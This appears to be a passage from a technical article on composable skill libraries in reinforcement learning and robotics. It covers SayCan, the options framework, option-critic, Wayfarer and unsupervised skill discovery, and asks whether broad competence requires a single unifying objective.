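# Composable skill libraries and broad competence without a unifying objective

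## What it means to be broadly skilled without a single goal

A skill library is a stored, usually growing set of skills, which are reusable behaviors that last several steps and that an agent can call as units. Researchers build these libraries for robots, game-playing programs and agents that run on large language models. An agent can handle a new task by composing its skills, which means sequencing them, calling one inside another or blending them. Its breadth is the range of tasks it can do, including tasks for which nobody stored a ready-made solution. Artificial intelligence researchers have long asked whether an agent could become very broad in this way without pursuing any one overall goal, and they now have working systems to test this on.

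A household robot might have a dozen skills, such as finding a sponge, picking it up, going to the table, opening a drawer, and carrying an object to a person. When someone says that a drink has spilled, the robot could run any of the twelve, but most would be useless at that moment, so something has to choose which skill runs next and which runs after that.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen robot of this kind, called SayCan. For each skill in the robot's library, a language model gives the probability that the skill's description is a sensible next step for the instruction, and a second function estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's present situation. The system multiplies the two, runs the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of steps so far and repeats until it selects "done". In an invented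 example with no sponge in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.5 for relevance but 0.02 for feasibility, a product of 0.01, while "find a sponge" scores 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for the sponge first. In the real spill test, it found a sponge, picked it up and brought it to the person.

Human raters judged SayCan's plan correct for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and its execution successful for 74%. When the researchers removed the feasibility estimate and let the language model choose alone, correct plans fell to 67%. The skills were the same in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from how the system chose among them. New skills were easy to add. The researchers put drawer skills on the list, with their success estimates and one example in the language model's prompt. The system then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly without getting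 worse at anything else, but the arm completed only a third of them.

*Pixel* (2026) describes a more recent home robot with a stricter planner. The planner is a language model that can also read images, and it may combine only skills from a fixed list, for instance tidying the couch pillows and then fetching a snack. After each skill, it checks the camera image against a written description of the expected result. If any part of a request has no match on the list, the planner rejects the whole request.

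Most of what people want from household robots requires combining skills. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim et al., 2026) collected 1,443 requests from 108 people and found that 96.0% need more than one skill, and 59.8% need at least four, if the robot has to work every appliance by hand. In its simulated home, two current robot-control models completed none of 120 test episodes, with or without a planner. Much of the trouble was physical, with the robots stalling at navigating, grasping and opening doors. But putting skills in the right order was also difficult. Even with a perfect executor in place of the robot's body, the best planner got through only 57.3% of its plan.

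### The claim and its rival

The claim examined here is that a system can become broadly competent by accumulating and recombining skills, without needing to pursue a single goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a classic version of this claim in his book *The Society of Mind*. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he wrote that the power of human intelligence comes from its diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle".

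The rival view, called the relocation argument, starts from the robot at the spill, which needs something to choose among its skills. This controller could be a learned policy, a planner, a fixed rule, a language model or a person. To choose well, it has to consider what each skill would bring about. On this view, a skill library moves goal pursuit into the controller rather than removing it from the system. SayCan seems to support the argument, because the product it maximises estimates how likely each skill is to advance the instruction.

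The two claims conflict less than they appear to, because the relocation argument is about how the controller picks a skill at a given moment, while the original claim is about whether one goal accounts for everything the system does.

### States, rewards and policies

Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), an overview of how such agents acquire skills, sets out the standard terms. At each time step the agent is in a state. The robot's state is where it stands, what it holds and where things are. The agent then takes an action. The smallest kind, a primitive action, lasts one step, such as a slight turn of a joint. The environment returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state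 and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return G is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the next reward adds about 0.35 to the return. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

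One family of methods learns the values of actions and then takes the best one. The best-known member, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate is 0.5, the step brings no reward, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 0.8. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.72, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.522. After many such steps, a distant reward affects the estimated values of the early actions that led to it. Methods in the other family, called policy gradients, adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return instead of updating value estimates this way.

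SayCan's feasibility estimate is a value in this sense, because the expected return of a skill that earns 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, is its probability of success.

The formalism gives an agent one reward to maximise, and *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a single reward to explain everything an agent can do. Its example is also a kitchen robot, whose sole goal is cleanliness. To reach that goal, the robot must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they are, and even persuade children to make less mess. A single goal also settles how these abilities fit together, which Silver and colleagues consider an unsolved problem when each ability is built separately. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a signal of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and developed openings, tactics and endgame play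 as parts of one whole.

This is a strong case that one reward can produce many abilities, but it does not show that a single reward is necessary. Silver and colleagues note that quite different rewards, such as a healthy-eating index or the user's approval, would also give a kitchen robot perception and manipulation. This makes it hard to infer any particular goal from the robot's range of abilities. A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), objects that intelligence has to weigh conflicting objectives and proposes a list of rewards in place of a single number. The exchange draws on the older "reward hypothesis", that every goal can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Bowling and colleagues, works out the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it.

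### Four places where an objective can sit

A robot trained only for cleanliness and a robot with a dozen separately trained skills might behave identically at the sink. To tell them apart, one has to check four places where their objectives might be.

Each skill can be trained with its own objective. Ahn and colleagues trained skills both by imitation of human demonstrations and by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement-learning case, a skill earned its reward when two out of three people who watched a video agreed that the robot had carried out the command. The objective for "pick up the can" therefore did not depend on why someone might want the can picked up, such as a spill or a thirsty visitor. Klissarov and colleagues note that the definition of an option, the formal counterpart of a skill in reinforcement learning, does not require it to optimise anything. Many methods give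 each option a reward separate from the environment's reward, while in others the behaviour is copied from demonstrations or written as code.

The rule that decides which skills enter the library can also contain an objective. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) includes such a rule in its instructions to a language model that manages a simulated household agent's skills. After each episode, the model may add a skill only if it is new and useful, merge it with an existing one that covers the same situation, or drop one that the episode has shown to be wrong. Judging whether a skill is "useful" requires a standard that no individual skill contains. In *CHASE* (2026), a robot agent requests a new skill when its present ones are insufficient, so the tasks it encounters influence which skills are added. For SayCan, people proposed 551 skills and used those that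 performed well and were suited to being combined.

According to the relocation argument, the unifying goal lies in the choice of which skill runs. SayCan's controller ranks skills by how much it expects each one to contribute to the instruction. A timer that starts the vacuuming at nine and the dishwasher at noon is also a controller, but it would start both even if the floor were spotless and the dishwasher empty.

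Finally, an objective can belong to whoever sets the task. In SayCan, a user who has spilled a drink supplies the objective by asking for help, and the procedure ends when "done" is selected. The selection rule doesn't carry that objective over to the next request, which may come from someone else who wants something incompatible.

The cleanliness robot both learns and uses its abilities to serve one objective. SayCan's objectives are spread across four places: the skills, each of which is meant to succeed at a short command; the library, which holds what the designers judge belongs there; the controller, which is meant to make progress on the current instruction; and the user, who may want anything. An objective missing from one of these places may appear in another, so every system discussed below, including Voyager in Minecraft, needs to be checked in all four.

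### Goal-directed behaviour and a unifying objective

An agent is goal-directed if it chooses behaviour because of the expected outcome, so it chooses differently when the outcome or the route to it changes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines goal-directedness similarly, as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A unifying objective is a single goal or reward that explains a system's choices across all its tasks, and a system can have one without being goal-directed, or the reverse.

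A driverless taxi pursues each passenger's destination in turn. If a road is closed, it finds another, and if the passenger decides on the station instead of the airport, it turns round. Every trip is goal-directed, but no single destination explains a week of trips. A human driver would be a less clear example, because earning fares may well be the driver's single goal. The goal "go where the passenger asks" fits every trip the driverless taxi makes, but only because the passengers choose the destinations. It does not rank the airport above the station or provide a reason to cut one trip short for a better one. An objective that covered the whole week, such as total fares, would do both.

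*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how natural selection equips animals with internal stand-ins for fitness. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Fitness explains why the reflex exists, as it explains the liver and the lungs, but the reflex responds to the taste, so the animal spits out harmless bitter berries too. Minsky made the stronger claim, in an interview recorded in 2011, that animals have no survival instinct, only "a collection of mechanisms" that each solve some problem. Heylighen, by contrast, credits whole organisms with an inherent drive to maintain themselves, and a thirsty animal that travels far to find water does look goal-directed. The two disagree about the whole animal, but on either account the spitting reflex improves fitness without being directed at it.

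### Why the answer matters

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that a sufficiently capable system must behave as though it maximised one utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes. This assumption rests partly on coherence arguments, which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates with fruit. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original apple and less money. Only an agent that maximises expected utility avoids all such losses. But any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, so coherence alone does not imply goal-directedness, let alone a goal with wide scope. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) adds that a system of many AI services need not maximise any utility function, even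 if each service is rational on its own. If skill libraries can provide broad competence under a controller that takes up one bounded task after another, then breadth alone is poor evidence of a single overriding goal. Grace replies that inconsistent preferences waste effort, which puts some pressure on any system with preferences to become more coherent and, usually, more goal-directed. AI Impacts leaves open how strong that pressure is.

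## Options: skills with a start condition and a stop condition

The standard mathematical definition of a skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), which calls a skill an option and gives it three parts. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π gives the probability of each primitive action while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

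In an option for opening a door, I contains the states in which there is a door, π is a policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β is 1 once the door is open. A robot's option for docking with its battery charger might start only where the charger is in sight, and stop when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. Without the second stop condition, a failed attempt could go on forever. Some options also need a time limit. Their policy and stopping rule must then depend on what has happened since the option began, not only on the present state.

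A primitive action is also an option, one that always stops after one step, so a controller can choose from a list that mixes single steps with long behaviors. Two options in sequence make a new option. "Open the door" followed by "walk through" works if the first ends in a state where the second may start. If the door jams and the opening option gives up, the robot can't start "walk through". The start and stop conditions determine which skills in a library can follow one another.

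### How the controller chooses

The controller in this formalism is a policy over options, written μ. It assigns a probability to each option that can start in the current state. The chosen option runs until it stops, and then μ chooses again.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that every action takes one time step, which is false of options. Sutton and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, meaning one whose actions can take different lengths of time. Such a process needs a definite expected reward for each action in each state, and definite probabilities for where the action ends and how long it takes. Options meet these requirements because what happens during an option depends only on the option and the state in which it started. Mathematicians had already worked out how to plan and learn in semi-Markov processes,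 so their methods apply directly. Q-learning, for example, changes very little. If option o has run for k steps from state s to state s′ and collected a discounted reward of r, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

When γ = 0.9 and an option takes five steps, the agent multiplies the value of the new state by 0.59, instead of the 0.9 it would use after a single step.

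The best values that a controller can achieve with a given set of options satisfy a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = max [r(s, o) + Σ p(s, o, s′) V(s′)]

The maximum is over the options that may start in s, and the sum is over the states s′ in which an option may stop. The term r(s, o) is the expected discounted task reward collected while the option runs. The term p(s, o, s′) is the probability that the option stops in s′, with each duration k weighted by γᵏ so that later stops count for less.

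The task reward enters this equation directly in r(s, o) and indirectly in V(s′), which adds up later rewards. It does not appear in the option's start condition, policy or stopping rule. For a new task, the controller needs new values, but the skills can stay the same. To that extent the equation supports the relocation argument, because the task's goal is in the controller. The options may still have goals of their own. Sutton and colleagues also train options separately, for instance by giving an option a value of 1 for ending in a particular place and 0 for ending anywhere else. They assume that someone supplies these subgoals and leave open where good ones come from.

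### Four rooms

The main example in "Between MDPs and semi-MDPs" is a grid of four rooms, each with two hallways leading out. The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move succeeds with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions, with probability 1/9 each. If it hits a wall, it stays put. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, every other reward is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The designers provide eight hallway options, two for each room. Each option moves the agent along a shortest path to one of the room's hallways while avoiding the other, and stops when the agent is out of the room.

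To plan a route to a goal in a hallway, the agent starts with a value of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, then applies the Bellman equation to every state in repeated sweeps. With primitive actions only, correct values spread outward by one cell per sweep, so most of the grid is still at zero after two sweeps. With the hallway options, the first sweep gives correct values to every cell in the two rooms beside the goal, and the second gives them to the rest of the grid. The agent then has a complete and optimal policy, although later sweeps change the values slightly.

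Suppose a hallway option takes the agent from a cell to the goal in four steps half the time and in six steps the other half. Then p is 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.59, and since the goal is worth 1, the cell is worth 0.59. Planning with options is fast because the planner gets that number from one calculation, without first working out the values of the cells in between.

This case suits the options unusually well because some of them end exactly at the goal. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never complete the task, since they all lead to hallways. A learning agent with only these options sometimes reached the goal, but only when it slipped there by chance while moving between hallways. In the long run it did worse than agents that also had primitive actions.

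Adding the four primitive actions to the library solved the problem. For two sweeps, values spread cell by cell from the goal. Once they reached a hallway, the hallway options spread them from room to room. By the fourth sweep the values were close to correct everywhere, whereas primitive actions alone would have covered only the cells within three steps of the goal.

A fixed library thus contains someone's guess about where the agent will need to go. No controller can combine eight routes to hallways into a reliable route to the middle of a room. The home robot Pixel has the same limitation, since its planner rejects requests that its skills don't cover. Keeping primitive actions in the library removes the limitation but gives the planner more to consider. In a typical cell, hallway options alone give it two choices, each with two likely endings. Primitive actions alone give it four choices,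 each with four possible next cells, and with both sets it has to compare all six.

### The same behavior without the hierarchy

Every policy over options has a corresponding flat policy, which directly picks the primitive action that the controller and its options would produce at each step. The flat policy may need to remember which option is running. For example, a robot arm halfway between a table and a shelf should move one way if it is picking an object up and another way if it is putting one down.

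Options therefore do not make any new behavior possible. Klissarov and colleagues note that primitive actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, while restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may rule that policy out. Options change how quickly an agent finds a good policy, as with the two sweeps in the four rooms. A long, orderly sequence of actions could come from a library of skills or from a single policy without one, so watching an agent gives only limited evidence of which it has.

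### Dropping an option early

So far the controller has had to wait for each option to finish, which can be wasteful. If someone else wipes up the spill while a robot is fetching a sponge, the robot should reconsider right away rather than after it reaches the sponge.

Sutton and colleagues let the controller interrupt an option before its stop condition is met. At each step, the controller compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with the current option, with V(s), the value of choosing again, and drops the option if continuing is worth less. They prove that, if these values are correct for the original policy, interrupting never makes the policy worse and makes it strictly better from any state where there is some chance of an interruption.

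One test of interruption used a navigation task with seven landmarks and an option for walking straight to each. When the agent had to finish each option before starting another, its best route took 600 steps. With interruption, it turned toward the next landmark before reaching the current one, which shortened the route to 474 steps. The best possible route in primitive actions took 425. Interruption required almost no extra computation, because the agent had already calculated the values it was comparing.

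Interruption also makes the system more responsive to its goal, because the controller can take account of a changed outcome at every step instead of waiting for the current option to end. In the extreme case, it switches to the best option at every step, so an option may run for only one step. Even then, options are useful because planning with them produced the values faster than planning with primitive actions would have.

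### When the skills don't fit the task

Options can also slow an agent down or make it fail. Sutton and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding options slowed planning when the initial value estimates were too high. They also mention research on older planning programs, where searching a large stock of stored action sequences took more time than the sequences saved. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door that sticks. A skill for opening doors spares the agent from learning the motor control, but the skill fails if the door needs an unusual push and jiggle, and an agent without access to lower-level actions cannot get through.

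Badly matched options often harm exploration, the way an agent gathers experience before it knows what is worth doing. Klissarov and colleagues cite *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) as evidence that such options can make exploration extremely poor. This could happen in the four rooms, where an agent that tries hallway options at random will spend most of its time in and near hallways. If the goal is in a far corner, the agent might find it sooner by wandering one step at a time.

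The same link helps to explain the successes. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined the practical benefits of hierarchy in simulated control tasks and traced most of them to better exploration. In 2024 Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama reached a similar conclusion mathematically for deterministic environments with rare rewards. Their results suggest that skills help more with exploration than with learning from existing experience. Skills also help less when solutions are hard to compress, meaning that the routes to different goals share few long stretches that a skill could cover. Simple skills that replay a fixed sequence of actions may even make learning worse.

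### Learning options from the task reward

People designed the hallway options by looking at the map. For a robot or a video game with no obvious map, it would be better if the agent could find its own options. The simplest idea is to let the task reward shape them.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) showed in *The Option-Critic Architecture* how an agent can learn the options' policies, their stopping rules and the controller together, adjusting all of them to raise the expected return. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent learns each stopping rule through a gradual form of interruption, based on the advantage of the current option, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s). If the advantage is negative, the agent could do better by choosing again, so learning raises the probability of stopping in that state.

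In a four-rooms test, Bacon and colleagues put the goal in the east doorway and, after 1,000 episodes, moved it to a random spot in the lower right room. Over 350 runs, the option-critic agents recovered from the change faster than two kinds of agent that used only primitive actions. Agents with four or eight options tended to stop their options near doorways, although they had been given no information about doorways. With eight options and a deep neural network, the method also beat DQN, an earlier agent, in three of four Atari games.

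Option-critic trains its options and controller with one reward, so the task's objective is built into each skill as well as the controller. In the four rooms, by contrast, the options led to hallways whatever the task was.

#### Why learned options shrink

Without an added constraint, these options tend to become very short. The controller mostly picks the best option, so V(s) is usually the highest of the option values. The best option then has an advantage of zero, and every other option has a negative one. Small errors in the estimates keep changing which option looks best, and each change raises some option's stopping probability. The task reward doesn't counteract this, because primitive actions are enough for an optimal policy.

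*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports that in Atari games the average probability of stopping rose quickly to 100%, so each option lasted one step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, describes the opposite failure, in which the controller picks one option and uses it for the whole task. In both cases the library is no longer useful, because the system is back to a single policy over primitive actions.

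Bacon and colleagues had already added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option could continue when it was nearly as good as the best. Harb and colleagues turned this into a deliberation cost η, a penalty the agent receives whenever it switches options. The agent then has a reason to drop an option only if switching gains more than η. Longer options incur the penalty less often. With η = 0.02, an option that stops after every step loses 0.02 per step, while one that continues with probability 0.9 after each step loses about 0.002 per step.

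In the maze game Amidar, an agent with this cost kept each option for long stretches and switched options at intersections. In the simpler of two versions of the method, a cost of 0.02 raised the Amidar score from 512 to 880, and the score in another game, Hero, from 2,625 to 20,100. But at a cost of 0.03 the Hero score fell to 13,490, and one setting of the other version scored 0.

Because of this sensitivity, *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) removes the task reward from the stopping rule. Its options learn to stop in a small, predictable set of states, while each option's policy still learns from the reward. The overview also describes Interest Option-Critic, which addresses the opposite failure, in which one option takes over. It learns where each option may start, so that no option is available everywhere.

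The deliberation cost and the predictability rule both add a preference that isn't in the task reward. This suggests that a reward for a single task gives an agent little reason to build a library of reusable skills. An agent with many tasks ahead might have more reason, because reusing a skill could make up for the effort of learning it.

#### A re-examination of option-critic

In a version of the four rooms where each step gives a reward of −1, more options made option-critic faster even when none of them could act as a skill. Researchers had taken this kind of improvement as evidence for the value of skills. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, tested that interpretation by making every option stop after every step, which should have removed the improvement if it came from lasting skills. Ordinary option-critic needed 963 steps on average with one option and 117 with eight.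 With the change, it needed 963 with one and 122 with eight.

The benefit came from a fault in the way each option learned. An option's policy committed almost completely to the first action that looked good in a state, then stopped trying the others. In one variant, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But with eight options, the share of states in which all of them were stuck fell to 4%, so the extra options served as backups. When Liu and Jing made the agent take a random action one time in ten during training, the average with a single option fell from 963 steps to 37, and adding more options made performance worse.

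The result concerns one algorithm, and the exact measurements come from a small grid. It doesn't affect the planning results with hand-made hallway options. But it removes one of the best-known pieces of evidence that an agent can learn useful skills from task reward alone. It also means later work should compare an agent that has skills with one that explores well without them.

### Wayfarer: options from the structure of a game

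*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that nearly meets this standard. Wayfarer learns its options from the structure of the environment and uses the task reward only to decide when to run them.

The structure comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each state is a point in the graph, and a link joins states that can follow one another. In the simplest version, the diagonal of the matrix gives the number of links at each state, and each linked pair gets an entry of −1. For a corridor of three cells, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each cell, and the three eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. A higher eigenvalue means that the numbers change more sharply between neighbors.

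The constant eigenvector doesn't distinguish between states, but (1, 0, −1) falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other. An agent rewarded for moving to states with higher values will walk to one end, and one rewarded for moving to lower values will walk to the other. In a larger environment, the smooth eigenvectors change slowly among densely linked states and faster across bottlenecks such as doorways. Following them takes the agent through the bottlenecks to places it would rarely reach by chance, without anyone having to mark those places as goals.

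#### Three networks

An Atari game has too many possible screens to write out this matrix, so Wayfarer estimates the eigenvectors with a neural network while it plays. Two more networks learn the skills and the task.

The representation network learns six of these smooth functions from the screens the agent has seen. A slow change on the screen may have nothing to do with the agent, and rewarding a skill for it would be pointless, so the network is also trained to predict, from two screens, which action the agent took after the earlier one. This favors features the agent can control. Lintunen and Machado compared networks with and without this task in Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road. The smoothest function followed the two slowest cars without the task and the player's position on the road with it.

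The skill network discards the constant function and learns ten options, two for each of the other five functions, with one raising the function's value and the other lowering it. Each option's intrinsic reward is the change in its function and does not include the game score. Each option stops with probability 0.2 at every step, so it lasts about five steps on average. Because this probability is fixed, the task reward cannot shorten these options as it shortens those of option-critic.

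The main network is the controller. It learns from the game score to estimate the value of the 10 options and the 18 primitive actions, and picks the one with the highest estimate. All three networks learn at the same time from the same experience, so the options keep changing as the agent sees more of the game.

#### Results on ten hard games

Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer separately on each of ten Atari games, using the same settings for all ten. Other researchers had singled out these games because progress on them had been slow. Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with published results from Rainbow and IQN, which choose only among primitive actions, and from DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practices in it. The table gives the median score over the available runs for six of the games, after 200 million frames of play.

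| Game | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | Human |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 | 1,188 |
| Beam Rider | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 | 16,927 |
| Skiing | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 | −4,337 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −41 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

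Wayfarer did best in games where the player has to travel a long way before scoring. In Private Eye, one option led the investigator to a gun, a key item in the case, after only 6% of the training. Getting there with primitive actions takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, Wayfarer was far behind the others, and in Skiing it scored below random play, which scores −17,098. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1, its mean score over the ten games was 0.54 and its median was 0.69.

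Such comparisons can't show how much of the result is due to options, because the agents differ in many other ways. To measure the effect of options, Lintunen and Machado trained a version of Wayfarer without them and tuned the amount of random variation in its choices so that it had a fair chance to explore. At 100 million frames, with three runs per game, the full agent scored 2.51 times as high by the median, 1.44 times as high by the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results), and 1.21 times as high by the ordinary mean. Options helped by every measure, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which average is used, because the ten games are very different.

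Another version kept the options but used them only for random exploration, so the controller never learned their value. It did about as well as the full agent in the games hardest to explore, but worse overall. Much of the options' benefit thus seems to come from taking the agent to new places, with a further gain from learning when to use them.

Some options also worked in places where the agent had never been. Lintunen and Machado took two options from very early in training on Montezuma's Revenge, when the agent had seen only the first room. In later rooms, one still moved right and went down ladders, while the other moved left along ropes, and both avoided the deadly skulls. These are selected examples, so they show that such transfer can happen, but not how often.

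#### From options back to primitive actions

The controller's reliance on its options changed during training. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, Lintunen and Machado sorted the agent's stored experience by room and counted how often the main network preferred an option to a primitive action. Random choice among the 28 options and primitive actions would pick an option 36% of the time. The network preferred options much more often than that soon after the agent discovered a room, but shifted to primitive actions as the room became familiar.

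The way Wayfarer stores its experience could explain this. When the controller starts an option, the agent records that choice for the first step and the primitive actions for the remaining steps. The main network learns the values of both. An option that finds a way across a new room therefore also provides examples of how to cross it one step at a time. The controller can then leave out any of the option's movements that the task didn't need. Lintunen and Machado call this distillation, and infer it from the pattern in that run.

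This is an example of the flat-policy equivalence in a learning agent. The options help the agent find a route, and a policy over primitive actions gradually replaces them along that route. An agent could gain much of its competence from a library of skills yet rarely use the library by the end of training, at least in places it knows well.

Wayfarer also separates two objectives that option-critic combines. Its skills learn to move along the main directions of the environment, while its controller learns to raise the score, which is a unifying objective within any one game. The separation is incomplete because the controller's choices determine which parts of the game the agent sees, and the skills can learn only from those parts. If the agent enters new rooms to raise the score, the representation and the ten options change to include them.

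## Learning skills before any task is given

Unsupervised skill discovery removes the influence that the task still had on Wayfarer's options. The agent first spends a long period learning a set of skills in an environment that gives no reward, and is given a task only afterwards. The task's reward therefore plays no part in shaping the library, even if the library turns out to be useful for the task.

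In most of this work, the skills share one neural network, which takes the state and a label z as input. Each value of z is a different skill. The label can be an item on a fixed list or a direction, such as a point on a circle. These skills are simpler than full options because the agent can start any of them in any state, and each runs for a fixed number of steps.

### Guessing the skill from the states

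An influential early method comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, and goes by the initials DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a label at random, with every label equally likely, and acts on it until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, takes each state the agent visited and estimates the probability of each label. Training adjusts the discriminator to give the true label a higher probability, and adjusts the policy to earn this intrinsic reward:

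r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true label, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With six skills, p(z) is 1/6. If the discriminator assigns the true label a probability of 0.9, the reward is 1.69, using natural logarithms. At chance, the reward is 0, and at a probability of 0.05 it is −1.20. The policy therefore learns to visit states that make its current skill easy to identify, which serves the discriminator's training objective as well as its own.

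The discriminator receives states but not actions, because actions can differ without affecting the world, as when two skills press on a cup with different force and neither moves it. Every skill label keeps the same probability of being drawn throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, instead learned which skills to draw, and it drew the most distinctive ones more and more often until only a handful got any practice. The policy also earns a bonus for acting randomly. To remain identifiable, a skill must then stay well away from the others' states, since a random step could otherwise carry it into them.

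With this reward alone, a simulated two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but not in a straight line. In two classic control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill, several skills solved the task in different ways, although the agent had never received the task's reward.

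### What the reward maximises

DIAYN's objective is based on mutual information, which measures how much the state reveals about the skill:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees a state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Adding the bonus for random actions, H(A | S, Z), gives the full objective:

F = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

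H(Z) is already as high as it can be, because all labels are equally likely. H(Z | S) is harder, since it depends on the true probability of each label in each state, and computing that would require a sum over everything the skills might do. DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate instead, which gives a lower bound:

F ≥ H(A | S, Z) + E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

E is the average over skills and the states they visit. The two sides differ by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the discriminator's, which is never negative and is zero when they match. Training the discriminator reduces this difference, while training the policy raises the bound.

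With two equally likely skills, H(Z) is one bit. If one skill stays in the left-hand room and the other in the right-hand room, every state identifies the skill, so H(Z | S) is zero and the mutual information is one bit. If each skill instead spends half its time in a shared hallway and behaves the same way there, half of the observed states identify the skill and the rest give no information about it. H(Z | S) is then 0.5 bits, and the mutual information falls to half a bit. If both skills always stay in the hallway, the mutual information is zero.

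Skills can still overlap in some states if later rewards make up for it. When Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room, its skills shared the hallway, where they couldn't be told apart, and then spread out in the room. They also prove that on a simple grid, without the randomness bonus, two skills do best by dividing the cells evenly. The bonus also favors a short border between the two sets of cells, since a skill can't move freely next to a border. Short borders often fall at doorways, the same bottlenecks that Laplacian options cross.

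### Skills that differ without going anywhere

The mutual information between skills and states depends on whether the skills' states overlap, not on how far apart they are. If one skill covers part of a building and a second covers the rest, any state identifies the skill, and the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two skills. It is also one bit if both skills make a humanoid robot stand still, one with the left hand slightly raised and the other with the right. Once the discriminator can identify the skill from any state, the agent gains nothing more by moving.

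Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference is enough to distinguish two skills, and relied on the randomness bonus to push them further apart. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, describe the extreme case, in which each skill visits only one state, different from the others', and the diversity objective is still at its maximum. In their maze, DIAYN and a related method, DADS, learned paths that were easy to tell apart, but neither had reached the right-hand side after 250,000 steps. Their method also rewards each skill for visiting states that are new to it.

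Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, took a different approach and rewarded distance. They measure it by the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to another, which makes sense even when the agent sees only camera images. A learned function φ gives each state a position in a space with few dimensions, under the constraint that states one step apart can be at most one unit apart. Two states with distant positions must then be many steps apart in the environment. Each skill z is a direction in this space, with the reward

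r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

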